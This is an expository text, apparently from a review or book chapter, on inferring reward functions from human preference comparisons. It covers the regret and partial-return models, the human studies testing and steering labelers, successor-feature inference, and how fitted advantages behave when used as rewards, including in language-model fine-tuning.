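### What regret leaves open

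Two reward functions with the same optimal advantages give every segment the same regret, so no number of regret-based choices can distinguish them, with or without noise. Skalse and colleagues show that such reward functions can differ only by two kinds of change, alone or combined.

One is potential shaping, the transformation from the background section that adds γh(s′) − h(s) to each reward. It lowers both Q* and V* in state s by h(s), so their difference stays the same. The other, which Skalse and colleagues call S′-redistribution, shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing their average. For example, a gamble with equally likely outcomes of 1 and 0 has the same average as one with outcomes of 11 and −10.

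The optimal advantages are one of these equivalent reward functions. Knox et al. (2023) explain why using them as rewards preserves the optimal policies. The best reward available in every state is then 0, so the optimal value of every state is also 0. The Q* of each action is therefore its immediate reward, which is the original advantage. The discount factor has no effect on Q* because the optimal value of the next state is always 0.

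This ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment and the discount factor stay the same. If either changes, equivalent reward functions can make different actions optimal, as with the chute in the nine-cell grid. Another example is the choice between a reward of 2 now and 3 one step later. At γ = 0.9, taking the 2 has an advantage of −0.7, so an agent that uses the advantages as rewards waits. It still waits if the discount factor falls to 0.5, although taking the 2 is then better.

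S′-redistribution can cause larger errors. Suppose the chance of winning the gamble falls from 50 to 40 per cent. With the true rewards of 11 for a win and −10 for a loss, the gamble is worth −1.6, so the safe action is better. With rewards of 1 and 0, the gamble is worth 0.4 and still appears better than the safe action. Any rewards of 0.5 + x for a win and 0.5 − x for a loss fit the original choices, but at the new odds their average is 0.5 − 0.2x, which can take any value depending on x.

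Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an action's transitions change, then for any value, some reward function that fits all the original choices gives the action that expected reward under the new transitions. This holds only if rewards can depend on the next state. If they depend only on the current state and action, the only remaining ambiguity is potential shaping.

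Partial return does better here if the labeler's mistakes are logistic. A labeler who judges by partial return picks a win over the safe action more reliably when the prize is 11 than when it is 1, so the choices contain information about the separate outcomes. Because regret averages the outcomes of each action, it identifies the best decision in the original environment well but the reward function itself poorly.

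Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed the practical effect of potential shaping. They inferred rewards from demonstrations, which can leave the same ambiguity. One experiment used random environments with 16 states, where only acting in one state gave a reward. When the inferred reward could depend on both state and action, their method recovered a shaped advantage function, and an agent using it did only slightly better than one acting at random after the transitions changed. When the inferred reward could depend only on the state, the method recovered the true reward and the agent performed optimally.

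In another test, Fu and colleagues moved a wall in a maze. Agents given rewards that depended on both state and action followed the old route, which the wall now blocked, while agents using their method with state-only rewards consistently reached the goal. Restricting rewards to depend only on the state would also rule out using the optimal advantages as rewards in the nine-cell grid, because they assign both 0 and −2 to moves from the centre cell. The guarantee that Fu and colleagues prove applies only if the true reward also depends on the state alone.

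Demonstrations from a second environment can also reduce the ambiguity. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) study experts who share a reward function but act under different transition laws. They prove that, if the two laws differ enough, demonstrations from two such experts can suffice to infer a reward that transfers to any transition law.

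The gamble shows why a second environment helps even when the observer learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. Suppose the observer knows that the safe action gives 0, and the labeler's choices are noisy enough to reveal the size of each regret. The observer can then infer that the gamble is worth 0.5 at even odds and −1.6 at a 40 per cent chance of winning. The only rewards consistent with both values are 11 for a win and −10 for a loss.

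## Collecting comparisons and testing whether people judge by regret

Partial return and regret both depend on a reward function, so testing which of them guides people's choices requires knowing what those people value. Knox and colleagues therefore taught their subjects a reward function through a driving game with fixed payoffs, then had them compare short segments of driving. As long as the subjects adopted the payoffs as their goal, the researchers could calculate the partial return and regret of every segment and check which predicted the answers better.

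### The delivery task

In the game, a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid, one cell up, down, left or right at a time. Moves are deterministic.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Move on white road | −1 |
| Move on brick | −2 |
| Coin in the cell | +1 on top of the road cost |
| Roadblock in the cell | −1 on top of the road cost |
| Reach the destination | +50, and the episode ends |
| Hit a sheep | −50, and the episode ends |

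Coins stay in place when the van drives over them, but a coin can at most cancel the penalty for a white cell, so driving in circles gains nothing. A van that drives into a house or the edge of the grid doesn't move and incurs the penalty for the surface it is on. The best plan from every cell ends at the destination.

Knox and colleagues designed the game so that people could easily spot bad driving but would struggle to find the best route from most cells. This makes the test harder for the regret model, which assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour.

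The researchers recruited subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The subjects read instructions that expressed the rewards in dollars and told them to maximise the van's financial outcome. Between instructions, they drove the van on small maps that each taught one or two rules, then drove two episodes on the real map. Each subject then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, most of them three steps long, by answering "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell".

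Of the 143 people who took part, Knox and colleagues removed 58 for scoring below 4.5 out of 7 on a comprehension quiz and another 35 for preferring, at least once, a segment in which the van hits a sheep to one in which it does not. The remaining 50 subjects gave 1,812 preferences over 1,245 different pairs of segments. Hitting a sheep is bad by both measures, so the second filter does not obviously favour either preference model. Together, though, the filters removed 65 per cent of the subjects, so the results describe people who understood the game well.

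### Do the start and end of a segment matter?

If people judge by partial return alone, the change in V* between a segment's first and last states should not affect their answers.

For all pairs in which segment 1 earned one dollar less than segment 2, the partial return model gives segment 1 the same chance of being preferred, somewhat below one half. Under the regret model, that chance rises with how much more the van's position improved during segment 1 than during segment 2.

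Knox and colleagues found that people's answers followed the second pattern. Preferences correlated with the change in V* when pairs with a difference of one dollar and pairs with a difference of two were tested separately (a rank correlation of at least 0.3, p < 0.0001). Only these two differences had enough informative pairs for the test. The p-value probably overstates the certainty, because the test treats all answers as independent although each subject gave dozens.

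The researchers then compared how well each model predicted the whole dataset. They gave both models the reward function they had taught the participants and fitted only its scale, which acts as the temperature. They fitted the scale on nine tenths of the answers, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every tenth had been used for testing.

| Preference model | Mean loss per answer | Average probability given to the actual answer |
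|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Three fitted weights | 0.548 | 58% |

The last column is exp(−loss), a geometric average. Regret has only a small advantage over partial return on a single answer, and neither model predicts much better than a coin toss. But over 1,812 answers, the loss difference of 0.047 per answer adds up to about 85, which makes the answers roughly 10³⁷ times as probable under regret. Even after heavily discounting answers that come from the same person, this is strong evidence that regret fits these data better than partial return.

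The losses look high partly because no model of this kind could bring them near zero. Neither model allows for ties, so each answer of "same" adds at least 0.69 to the total, and people also make mistakes. The last row of the table gives a more realistic target, the loss of a model with separate weights for a segment's partial return, the V* of its first state and the V* of its last state. This model contains the other two as special cases. Partial return achieves half of its improvement over chance, and regret achieves 83 per cent.

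| | Partial return | V* of last state | V* of first state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return model | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret model | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Fitted to people's answers | 1 | 0.94 | −0.53 |

So people gave almost full weight to where a segment ended, but only about half weight to where it began. The earlier nine-cell grid example compared a three-step detour from beside the goal with a perfect four-step walk from the far corner. Partial return favours the detour by 1, and regret favours the walk by 2. The fitted weights also favour the walk, but only by about 0.6.

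Marklund and Van Roy's bootstrapped return gives no weight to the first state. If people estimate the value of the last state correctly, the weights for this model are 1, 1 and 0. The fitted weights lie about halfway between these and the weights of the regret model. The delivery data are therefore much stronger evidence that people look beyond the end of a segment than that they fully account for a bad start.

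Knox and colleagues also tried adding a constant chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, but this did not improve any of the models.

### What one taught game can show

Knox and colleagues deliberately included many pairs for which the two models predict opposite preferences. This is a good way to tell the models apart, but the size of the gap between them depends on which pairs people saw, so a random sample of pairs could give a different gap.

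The lessons may also have encouraged subjects to think about what would happen after a segment, because subjects had practised complete trips and learned to care about the final total. People who compare video clips without such lessons might not look as far ahead.

No move in the game involves chance, so the study cannot show whether people judge the quality of a decision or its result, including luck. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can do either, depending on their training and how the researcher asks.

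### Steering people towards a model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this suspicion by trying to make people's answers fit a chosen model, rather than looking for a model that fits people better. In each experiment, they randomly assigned subjects to a control group or to a group they tried to steer towards one model. The table gives the share of answers that match each model's predictions for a labeler who never makes mistakes.

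| Intervention | Subjects (steered / control) | Target model | Match in control group | Match in steered group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the statistic | 39 / 42 | Partial return | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| | 43 / 42 | Regret | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| | 10 / 10 | Regret | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 / 10 | Partial return | 60.0% | 86.3% |
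| | 10 / 10 | Regret | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 / 9 | Partial return | 54.8% | 65.2% |
| | 9 / 9 | Regret | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| Rewording, game with chance | 10 / 10 | Change in expected return | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| | 10 / 10 | Regret | 65.9% | 61.2% |

In the first experiment, the screen showed a number beside each segment. One group saw the partial return, labelled a "score". Another saw the regret, labelled an "opportunity cost", along with the best possible score from the start and the best score still possible after the van's moves. Nobody told the subjects to use these numbers, but each group's judgements moved strongly towards the model that matched the number it saw (p < 0.01 for each).

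Some of this rise may come from differences in the pairs each group judged. In a second batch of pairs, one segment reached the end of the episode early. Such pairs may be easier to judge, because a gain or loss of 50 dollars stands out. They made up 46 per cent of the pairs in the partial return group and 41 per cent in the regret group, but only 21 per cent in the control group. The method is also only a proof of concept, because displaying these numbers requires already knowing the reward function.

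### Training people to compute regret

The training experiment avoided the first of these problems by using the same 500 pairs for every group. The two segments in each pair also started in the same cell, so the starting cell's value cancelled out and the researchers did not need to teach it. The regret group learned to add the "score so far" to the "biggest possible score increase" from the last cell, and to prefer the segment with the higher total. The partial return group learned to compare only the score so far.

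Subjects practised on other maps. They judged six pairs without guidance, then six with feedback on a worked rule, then six more after a warning about the rival rule. For the regret group, the warning was not to choose a path merely because it had the higher score so far. Each subject then judged 50 pairs from the delivery task without feedback.

Training moved both groups towards their target model (p < 0.01). The regret group moved less, but the control group already agreed with regret 69 per cent of the time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered whether the lessons had only taught people the payoffs better. If so, one group should have had the lowest loss under both models, but each trained group fitted its own model best. Better understanding may still have contributed, since the regret group also fitted partial return better than the control group did.

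In practice, a researcher who does not know the reward function cannot use it to train people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore repeated the lessons in the delivery game but tested subjects in a different game, in which a spaceship travels to Earth past asteroid fields, gold nuggets and space junk. A normal move subtracts 5 from the score, and a move through asteroids subtracts 15. Subjects learned this new scoring after they learned the rule for comparing segments.

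Partial return training carried over to the new game (p < 0.01), but regret training did not. The researchers suspect that learning to compute regret and then learning a second game tired people out. In a survey afterwards, the regret group rated the difficulty of staying focused at 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 for the partial return group. It also rated its skill at computing the statistic lower, at 4.6 compared with 6.0. Both differences were significant, and neither had appeared in the experiment with only one game.

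The ratings are better evidence that regret was harder to compute than that people were exhausted, since 2.4 is still near the easy end of the scale. Reluctance is an unlikely cause, because the regret group agreed with its rule more than the partial return group did. There was also little room for improvement, since the untrained group already matched regret 73 per cent of the time and even people who could read the regret off the screen in the first experiment reached only 76 per cent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that future training could appeal to intuition instead of arithmetic, since untrained people seem to follow regret without calculating anything.

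### Changing only the question

The simplest intervention changed only the wording of the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", the partial return group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and the regret group "Which path reflects better decision-making?". The researchers chose the wordings by voting among themselves.

Asking about immediate outcomes raised agreement with partial return by about ten percentage points, and the loss fell significantly (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making had no detectable effect (p = 0.685), but with nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a small effect.

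The control groups also provide evidence, because nobody tried to influence their answers. In all four experiments without chance, their answers matched regret more often than partial return, by 7 to 15 percentage points. One of these groups played the space game, so the original finding holds in at least one other task. In the last three experiments, however, both segments in a pair started in the same state, so those comparisons confirm that people consider where a segment ends but cannot show whether they also consider where it begins.

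### When luck plays a part

The last experiment separated decisions from luck by adding tunnels to the delivery game. A van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one at random, at no cost. Entering is a good gamble far from the destination, because the van may end up much closer, but a bad gamble when the van is already near. A van can therefore enter a tunnel wisely and come out in a poor place, or enter foolishly and come out beside the destination. Only change in expected return depends on where the van comes out.

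The control group's choices matched change in expected return 67.8 per cent of the time and regret 65.9 per cent of the time. With only ten people in the group, this difference is far too small to show which measure they used.

Rewording the question also gave inconclusive results. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" did not significantly improve the fit to regret (p = 0.412), and the share of matching answers fell. To encourage people to judge by change in expected return, the researchers asked another group "Which path do you prefer to start with?". This had no significant effect on the fit to that model (p = 0.876), but it significantly improved the fit to regret. Nobody predicted this effect, the group was small, and the researchers made several comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

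The evidence that regret describes people's judgments better than partial return does comes from tasks in which chance plays no part. The regret model requires people to give credit for a sensible gamble that lost, and it is not yet known whether they would.

### Evidence from other research

Knox and Hatgis-Kessell worked on both of these studies, so the second is not an independent check of the first. A separate group, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), offers indirect support in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. They argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by imagining how it will continue and what the writer could have done instead, and they cite psychological research on mental simulation and on comparisons with what could have happened. When they trained language models on this assumption, the models did better on mathematical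 benchmarks and human preference datasets.

These gains are weaker evidence than a direct prediction of people's choices, because a training method can succeed for reasons unrelated to how labelers think. Kim and colleagues' measure also differs from Knox and colleagues' regret, because it evaluates each action by what the behaviour policy would do next rather than by the best possible continuation. They point out that a labeler who expects a bad continuation may prefer the opposite segment.

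Other findings and proposals cast doubt on the assumption that labelers imagine optimal behaviour. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), including Knox, found in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* that people's beliefs about an agent's abilities change which segments they prefer. The model of Assmus and colleagues, which uses the displayed policy instead of the optimal one, lies between partial return and regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues left a test of bootstrapped return to future work. A direct comparison of these models would need segments with different start states, some randomness and agents that visibly make mistakes, because the models' predictions largely agree without these conditions.

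### Choices for anyone collecting comparisons

These experiments give no reason to replace the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" when a method assumes regret and the task doesn't involve chance. Asking about immediate outcomes helps if the method assumes partial return. Even then, people's answers matched partial return less often (65 per cent) than answers to the plain question matched regret (70 per cent).

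Collectors could also ask people to judge both outcomes and decisions. In a lottery example from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, judgements of outcomes show that winning is better than losing, while judgements of decisions show that buying a ticket is a mistake. Answers about outcomes could therefore supply the separate values that regret leaves undetermined.

Training is worthwhile when the statistic is easy to compute and people can practise in a similar task. However, subjects who learned a preference model took about twice as long as those who did not, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues paid them twice as much. Regret training changed answers only in the game where people had learned it. It helped less than partial return training because untrained people's answers already fit regret better than partial return.

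The interventions mostly improved the inferred reward functions, but even a labeler who follows the assumed model perfectly can provide too little information. In the same-game experiment, training people to use partial return made their answers fit the model better, yet the inferred reward functions often led to poor behaviour. The random pairs included too few in which one segment ends earlier than the other, which inference with the partial return model requires. Adding 50 such pairs with computer-generated answers improved the results.

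Collectors who assume people judge by regret can benefit from pairing segments that share a start state. The start state's value, which people seem to underweight, then cancels out, and the comparison is easier to explain. Such pairs also preserve the identifiability result from the previous section, because segments with zero regret still rank first among those that start in a given state. However, the collector must be able to return the environment to a chosen state, which is easy in a simulator but often difficult with a physical robot.

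Labelers answer "same" when they judge two segments equally good and "can't tell" when they have no judgement, so the two answers need different treatment. Both studies discarded the "can't tell" answers. These were rare in the training experiment, with 27 out of 500 in the control group, 9 in the regret group and 3 in the partial return group, so discarding them makes little difference here. In harder tasks, it could remove exactly the comparisons that people find difficult and make the remaining data look more consistent than people really are. Recording these answers separately takes no extra effort, and methods like that of Drago and colleagues can use some of them when objectives conflict.

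Collectors should also check that people understand the task. In the experiment on wording, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to remove 33 of 60 subjects. One simple check was the last comparison, which always paired a segment that ended in disaster with one that did not. Anyone who chose the disaster failed. To use this check in an unfamiliar domain, a collector would need at least one pair with an indisputable right answer.

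### Changing answers or changing what people want

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their reward function, not the reward function itself. Their experiments could not have detected a change in what people want, because the researchers gave the subjects their goal.

The surveys suggest that people can follow a rule without believing in it. Subjects trained on partial return followed that rule in most of their answers, but when asked how often they agreed that the better path was the one with the higher score so far, they gave average ratings of only 4.2 out of 7 in the first training experiment and 4.8 in the second. Subjects trained on regret gave their own rule average ratings of 6.3 and 6.6. Nobody asked these questions before the training, so the higher ratings could reflect what people already thought or what they had just learned.

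When labelers use their own values, it is harder to separate how they answer from what they want. To compute the highest possible final score, a person needs to know what each event is worth. The delivery game supplies these numbers, but a household robot does not come with a set value for a broken cup or a slow clean. A trainer who supplied one would be dictating part of the reward function that the comparisons are meant to reveal. Training labelers in an unrelated game avoids this, so it is a practical problem that regret training fails to carry over.

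Even without training, the circumstances can affect people's answers. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people changed their answers because they believed a learning system would use them, and sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a norm. They conclude that comparisons are more like survey answers than observations of a stable preference, and that those who collect them should design them as carefully as a survey.

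Their claim about wants could be tested with labelers who use their own values. A collector could randomly assign them to questions about either outcomes or decisions, then fit each group's answers with the matching preference model. If the wording affects only how people answer, both sets of answers should lead to similar policies, as long as the pairs contain enough information for each model and people's answers fit that model closely. A large difference under those conditions would suggest that the wording also influenced what people valued.

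## Learning a reward function from comparisons

Once people have compared the segments, an observer can look for the reward function that best explains their choices, usually by adjusting a candidate until the cross-entropy loss stops falling. With partial return as the score, each adjustment takes little computation. With regret, V* and Q* change at every adjustment, so an exact method would have to solve the decision problem again each time, possibly thousands of times. Knox and colleagues note that inverse reinforcement learning began with the same computationally demanding inner loop.

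Their 2022 paper replaces the exact values with estimates. The method prepares a set of policies in advance, then estimates each one's value under any candidate reward function.

### Pricing a stock of policies

The method assumes that rewards are linear, meaning that the reward for each step is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as whether the van hits a roadblock. Only the weights are unknown, and the delivery task has six of them.

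For a smaller example, suppose the eight-cell corridor has a left exit in cell 1 and a right exit in cell 8. The three features of a step are the step itself, arrival at the right exit and arrival at the left exit. From cell 3, a walker who always goes right reaches the right exit in five steps, so the feature totals are (5, 1, 0). A walker who always goes left has totals of (2, 0, 1).

These totals are the successor features of the two policies. More generally, a policy's successor features are the expected discounted sums of the features from a given state onward. They do not depend on the weights, so the method needs to compute them only once. Multiplying them by the weights of a candidate reward function gives the policy's value under that candidate, and the highest value among the policies in the stock serves as the estimate of V*.

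| Weights (step, right exit, left exit) | Always right | Always left | Estimated V* of cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1, 10, 0 | −5 + 10 = 5 | −2 + 0 = −2 | 5 |
| −1, 4, 3 | −5 + 4 = −1 | −2 + 3 = 1 | 1 |

Q* is calculated in the same way, except that the first action is fixed. Under the first weights, the best continuation after a step left from cell 3 is to go right from then on. This takes seven steps in all and is worth 3, so the step left has a regret of 5 − 3 = 2. Under the second weights, the step left has a regret of 0 and the step right a regret of 2.

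If a labeler prefers the step left to the step right, the regret model gives that preference a probability of 12 per cent under the first weights and 88 per cent under the second. Switching to the second weights lowers the loss from 2.13 to 0.13, and evaluating this change takes a few multiplications.

No policy in the stock can be worth more than an optimal one, so the estimate of V* is never too high. It can be far too low if the stock contains nothing suitable. With weights of (1, 0, 0), the best plan is to pace up and down forever, and its return has no upper limit, but the estimate for cell 3 from the two policies in the stock is only 5. A poor stock can even make the estimated regret negative, which exact regret can never be. If the stock contained only "always left", the estimated value of cell 7 under the first weights would be −6. The step right into the exit would be worth 9, so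 the estimated regret would be −6 − 9 = −15.

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random weights, find the optimal policy for them and compute its successor features. Keep the policy if it is new, and stop after 300 duplicates in a row.
2. Estimate the regret of every segment in the data under the current weights.
3. Compute the loss and shift the weights in the direction that lowers it (gradient descent).
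4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds, and return the weights that had the lowest loss.

Gradient descent works better with smooth functions, and a maximum switches abruptly from one policy to another. Knox and colleagues therefore replaced the maximum with a softmax-weighted average of the policies' values, using a temperature (0.001) low enough that the average is almost the maximum. They also removed every policy that was optimal under the true reward function from the set, since a real observer would be unlikely to have one. For the delivery task, this left successor features from 70 random reward functions.

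### Results with simulated labelers

Knox and colleagues first tested the method on simulated labelers that follow the assumed model exactly. They generated 100 random delivery grids, with 15 to 150 cells and varying rewards. In each grid, one labeler judged pairs of random three-step segments by regret, and another judged the same pairs by partial return. They then fitted the matching model to each set of answers and found the best policy for the inferred rewards. They called a policy near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1.

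| Comparisons per grid | Near-optimal with regret (of 100 grids) | Near-optimal with partial return (of 100 grids) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

Regret did better regardless of the number of comparisons and whether or not the labelers made mistakes. The difference in returns was statistically significant except with three comparisons. Three comparisons were enough in about half the grids, which shows how easy these problems are, with only a handful of weights to infer.

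The advantage depended on segment length. With error-free labelers, partial return improved markedly as segments grew longer, and at 20 steps the two models performed about equally well. One likely reason is that a longer segment includes more of the consequences of its early actions.

The difference was starker in another test, which involved chance. Some cells ended the episode with a gamble at even odds, and a safe cell ended it with a reward of 50. The regret model led to near-optimal behaviour in every grid. When the gamble's reward was 1,000 or −50, which makes it well worth taking, the partial return model failed in all ten grids, with or without mistakes by the labeler. When the reward was 100 or −1,000, the partial return model failed in all ten grids with error-free labelers and succeeded in all ten with noisy ones. This fits the earlier proof that when labelers choose by partial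 return, it may be possible to infer the size of a prize only from their mistakes.

### Results with people's answers

Knox and colleagues divided the 1,812 human answers from the delivery task into equal parts and used each model to infer a reward function from each part. With at least 181 answers per part, both models always led to near-optimal behaviour, though the regret model almost always led to a slightly higher return. With 18 to 91 answers per part, the regret model led to near-optimal behaviour more often. The difference in returns was significant except for the smallest parts (p = 0.076).

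This comparison favors the partial return model, because the researchers collected the data in two stages and designed the second only to help that model. With the 1,437 answers from the first stage, the regret model scored 0.999 and the partial return model scored −12.7, far worse than driving at random. The first stage lacked pairs in which one segment ends early, and such pairs prevent the added-constant problem described earlier. When the researchers removed only those pairs from the full dataset, the scores were again 0.999 and −12.7.

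Knox and colleagues also tried the model with three separately fitted weights, which had predicted people's answers better than regret did. The reward functions inferred with it led to good behaviour no more often than those inferred with regret. So a model that predicts people's answers better does not necessarily give a better reward function, at least with this amount of data.

The inferred rewards also carried over to new maps. On 100 other grids with the same payoffs, the regret and partial return models performed similarly for some sizes of training data, and the regret model did better for the rest. In the two clearest cases, the partial return model failed to reach near-optimal behaviour about twice as often as the regret model.

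### What stands in the way of larger tasks

The grids are far easier than most tasks where anyone would want to infer a reward function. Knox and colleagues gave the algorithm the right features, so it only had to find their weights. They could compute an optimal policy for any weights in moments, and a few dozen policies covered the possibilities reasonably well. Even so, the regret method ran more slowly than the partial return method, and its loss repeatedly fell and then spiked, so they kept the best weights instead of the last ones.

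They suggest several ways to relax these limits. If the features are unknown, a neural network could learn them, for example by predicting the next state or the time between two states. A task with few states could have a separate feature for every possible step, which would allow any reward function, but then nothing learned about one step would apply to another. The stock could include policies that imitate demonstrations, or grow during training by adding the best policy for the current candidate. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) explains that standard methods for learning values from experience can estimate successor features, because the features take the place of rewards in an ordinary value function.

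The algorithm does not seem to have been used beyond small grids. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used it again in their experiments on steering labelers, still in the delivery game and similar tasks. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026), a more recent paper by some of the same researchers, uses a different method to infer linear rewards for setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to diabetic patients and driving on a highway. Two language models, one acting as a stakeholder and the other as a facilitator, discuss the task and propose features, such as the share of the population in critical condition. A labeler then compares imagined trajectories, each only a list of feature totals, and the method fits the reward weights to the answers.

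This method produced reward functions that ranked real trajectories more accurately than those a language model wrote directly, and it matched or outperformed methods that collect real trajectories for comparison. But it scores trajectories by their sum of rewards. Regret can't be computed for an imagined trajectory, which contains no states and so has no V* at its start or end. The method therefore makes progress on finding features but avoids the problem of estimating optimal values. Kim and colleagues applied a form of regret to large language models, but they learn a policy without inferring a reward function.

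### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most systems that learn from comparisons still assume partial return. Many perform well, which is surprising if people really judge by regret. An early clue to why came from the 100 random grids, where the researchers also fitted each model to choices generated by the other. Fitting partial return to regret-based choices worked better than the reverse.

Knox and colleagues explain why in their 2023 paper. Fitting the partial return model means finding a number for each step such that the sums over segments predict the labeler's choices. These numbers need not be rewards. If the labeler judges by regret, the numbers that best predict the choices are the optimal advantages, because their sum over a segment is the negated regret. The fitted function then approximates A*, although its users call it a reward function.

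The previous sections showed that the exact A*, used as a reward function, leaves the optimal policies unchanged as long as the environment stays the same. It also makes them easier to learn. A* is what results from potential shaping with V* as the potential. Shaping adds γV*(s′) − V*(s) to the reward of each step, and averaging over the possible next states gives

E[r + γV*(s′)] − V*(s) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s) = A*(s,a)

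Ng, Harada and Russell recommended this potential when they introduced shaping in 1999. In the nine-cell grid, the true reward is −1 for every move, so a beginner learns nothing about direction until it happens to reach the goal. With shaping, a step towards the goal earns 0 and a step away earns −2, so the beginner can tell them apart immediately.

Knox and colleagues tested this with Q-learning, a method that estimates Q* by trial and error. They fitted an advantage function to 100,000 simulated regret-based comparisons in each of 100 grids and then used it as the reward. Agents learned faster with either the fitted function or the exact advantages than with the true reward.

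But an agent that knows the advantages can choose the action with the highest advantage in each state, without trial and error. Knox and colleagues call this acting greedily. In the version of the paper published in 2024, they report that this simpler method outperformed every variant that included a reinforcement learning step.

### How small errors decide when an agent stops

The best action in every state has an exact advantage of 0, but a fitted function only approximates this. Comparisons of equally long segments cannot determine a constant added to every fitted value, just as they cannot for rewards under the partial return model.

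The constant does not affect an agent that acts greedily, because it does not change which action has the highest value. But an agent that treats the values as rewards adds them up over time, so the constant accumulates with every step. For example, in the corridor with two exits, suppose the true weights are −1 for a step, 10 for the right exit and 0 for the left exit. Going right is always best. A step right has an advantage of 0, an ordinary step left has −2, and a step from cell 2 into the left exit has −5.

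| Constant added | Step right | Ordinary step left | One step right and one back | Best plan from cell 2 if the values are rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | Walk to the right exit |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1 | Pace up and down forever |
| −2 | −2 | −4 | −6 | Take the left exit (−7 instead of −12) |

A greedy agent walks to the right exit in all three cases.

Real fitting errors differ from state to state, so a single constant does not describe them. Knox and colleagues therefore look at loops (segments that start and end in the same state) and find the one with the highest total reward. If that total is positive, an agent can collect unlimited reward by repeating the loop forever, so it will avoid ending the episode. If every loop has a negative total, an agent that never stops accumulates unlimited negative reward, so it will try to end the episode.

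This predicts which agent does better. In a task where it is best to finish, a positive loop should hurt the agent that treats the values as rewards, because it never finishes. If all loops are negative, that agent should do at least as well as the greedy one, which may get stuck in a loop because of a local error. In a task where it is best to continue forever, both predictions reverse. (The paper's table of predictions lists the two methods the other way round, but only the order given here fits the reasoning in its text.) These predictions do not always hold. In the last row of the corridor table, the agent finishes at the wrong exit.

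Knox and colleagues tested the prediction in 90 grids of three to ten cells. In 60 it was best to finish, and in 30 it was best to go on forever. They varied the number of comparisons (10, 100 or 1,000), the length of the segments (one or two steps) and whether the labeler made mistakes, for 1,080 runs in total. The two agents performed equally well in all but 75 runs. The predicted agent did better in 73 of those, and in the other two both agents were near-optimal and differed by less than 0.1.

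So mistaking advantage for reward usually did no harm in these grids, and when performance differed, the loops almost always predicted the direction of the difference. However, nobody has worked out what makes the best loop positive or negative in a given case. A designer could check a fitted function for loops in a ten-cell grid, but this would be hard for a robot.

### A partial remedy

One way to remove the bias is to subtract the highest fitted value in each state from all the values in that state, so that the best action always has a value of 0. When Knox and colleagues did this in the 90 grids, the two agents performed identically. They nevertheless advise against it. A designer who is sure that labelers judge by regret does not need the subtraction, because the agent can simply choose the action with the highest fitted value in each state. If labelers instead judge by partial return,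 the subtraction may change which policies are optimal.

They instead suggest adding steps in the absorbing state and fixing their value at 0, which also helps the partial return model. Under the regret model, this does not require labelers to consider the time after the episode ends worthless. The absorbing state leaves no decisions to make, so the advantage there is 0 by definition.

In 30 random grids, these steps brought the highest fitted value in each state closer to 0, especially with larger datasets. The agent that treated the values as rewards improved greatly, while the greedy agent hardly changed. The highest values still did not reach 0, and Knox and colleagues warn that an arbitrary bias towards or against stopping often remains.

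The labelers in these experiments were all simulated and followed regret exactly. People follow it only roughly, so a function fitted to their answers may be a mixture that is neither reward nor advantage. The experiments therefore plausibly explain why the partial return model works in practice, but they do not show what existing systems have learned.

### An interpretation of language-model fine-tuning

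Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to the language models of 2022 and 2023, including ChatGPT, DeepMind's Sparrow and Meta's Llama 2. Their developers showed labelers different responses to a prompt, fitted a score to the labelers' choices and trained the model to produce high-scoring responses. In the terms used here, the conversation so far is the state, a complete response is an action, and each comparison is between segments of one step.

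The developers treated each response in training as a bandit problem, in which a choice has no effect on later choices. This is equivalent to using a discount factor of 0. But a response affects what the user writes next. If the learned score is a reward, a good policy should maximise its sum over the whole conversation. Knox and colleagues found no explanation of why the developers ignored the later turns. As noted earlier, the developers could not have used one-step comparisons by partial return to determine the discount factor.

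The procedure makes sense if the score is an optimal advantage. An optimal advantage includes the effect of an action on everything that follows, so choosing the highest-scoring response at each turn is the right policy for the whole conversation, whatever the discount factor.

Suppose a user asks for a travel plan without giving dates. The model can guess the dates, for a reward of 2, or ask for them, for a reward of 0 now and 3 on the next turn. As in the earlier example with these rewards, guessing has an advantage of −0.7 at γ = 0.9. A labeler who judges by reward prefers the guess 88 per cent of the time, so a model trained on those answers will guess. A labeler who judges by regret prefers the question 67 per cent of the time, so a model trained on those answers will ask, even though its training covers only the current turn.

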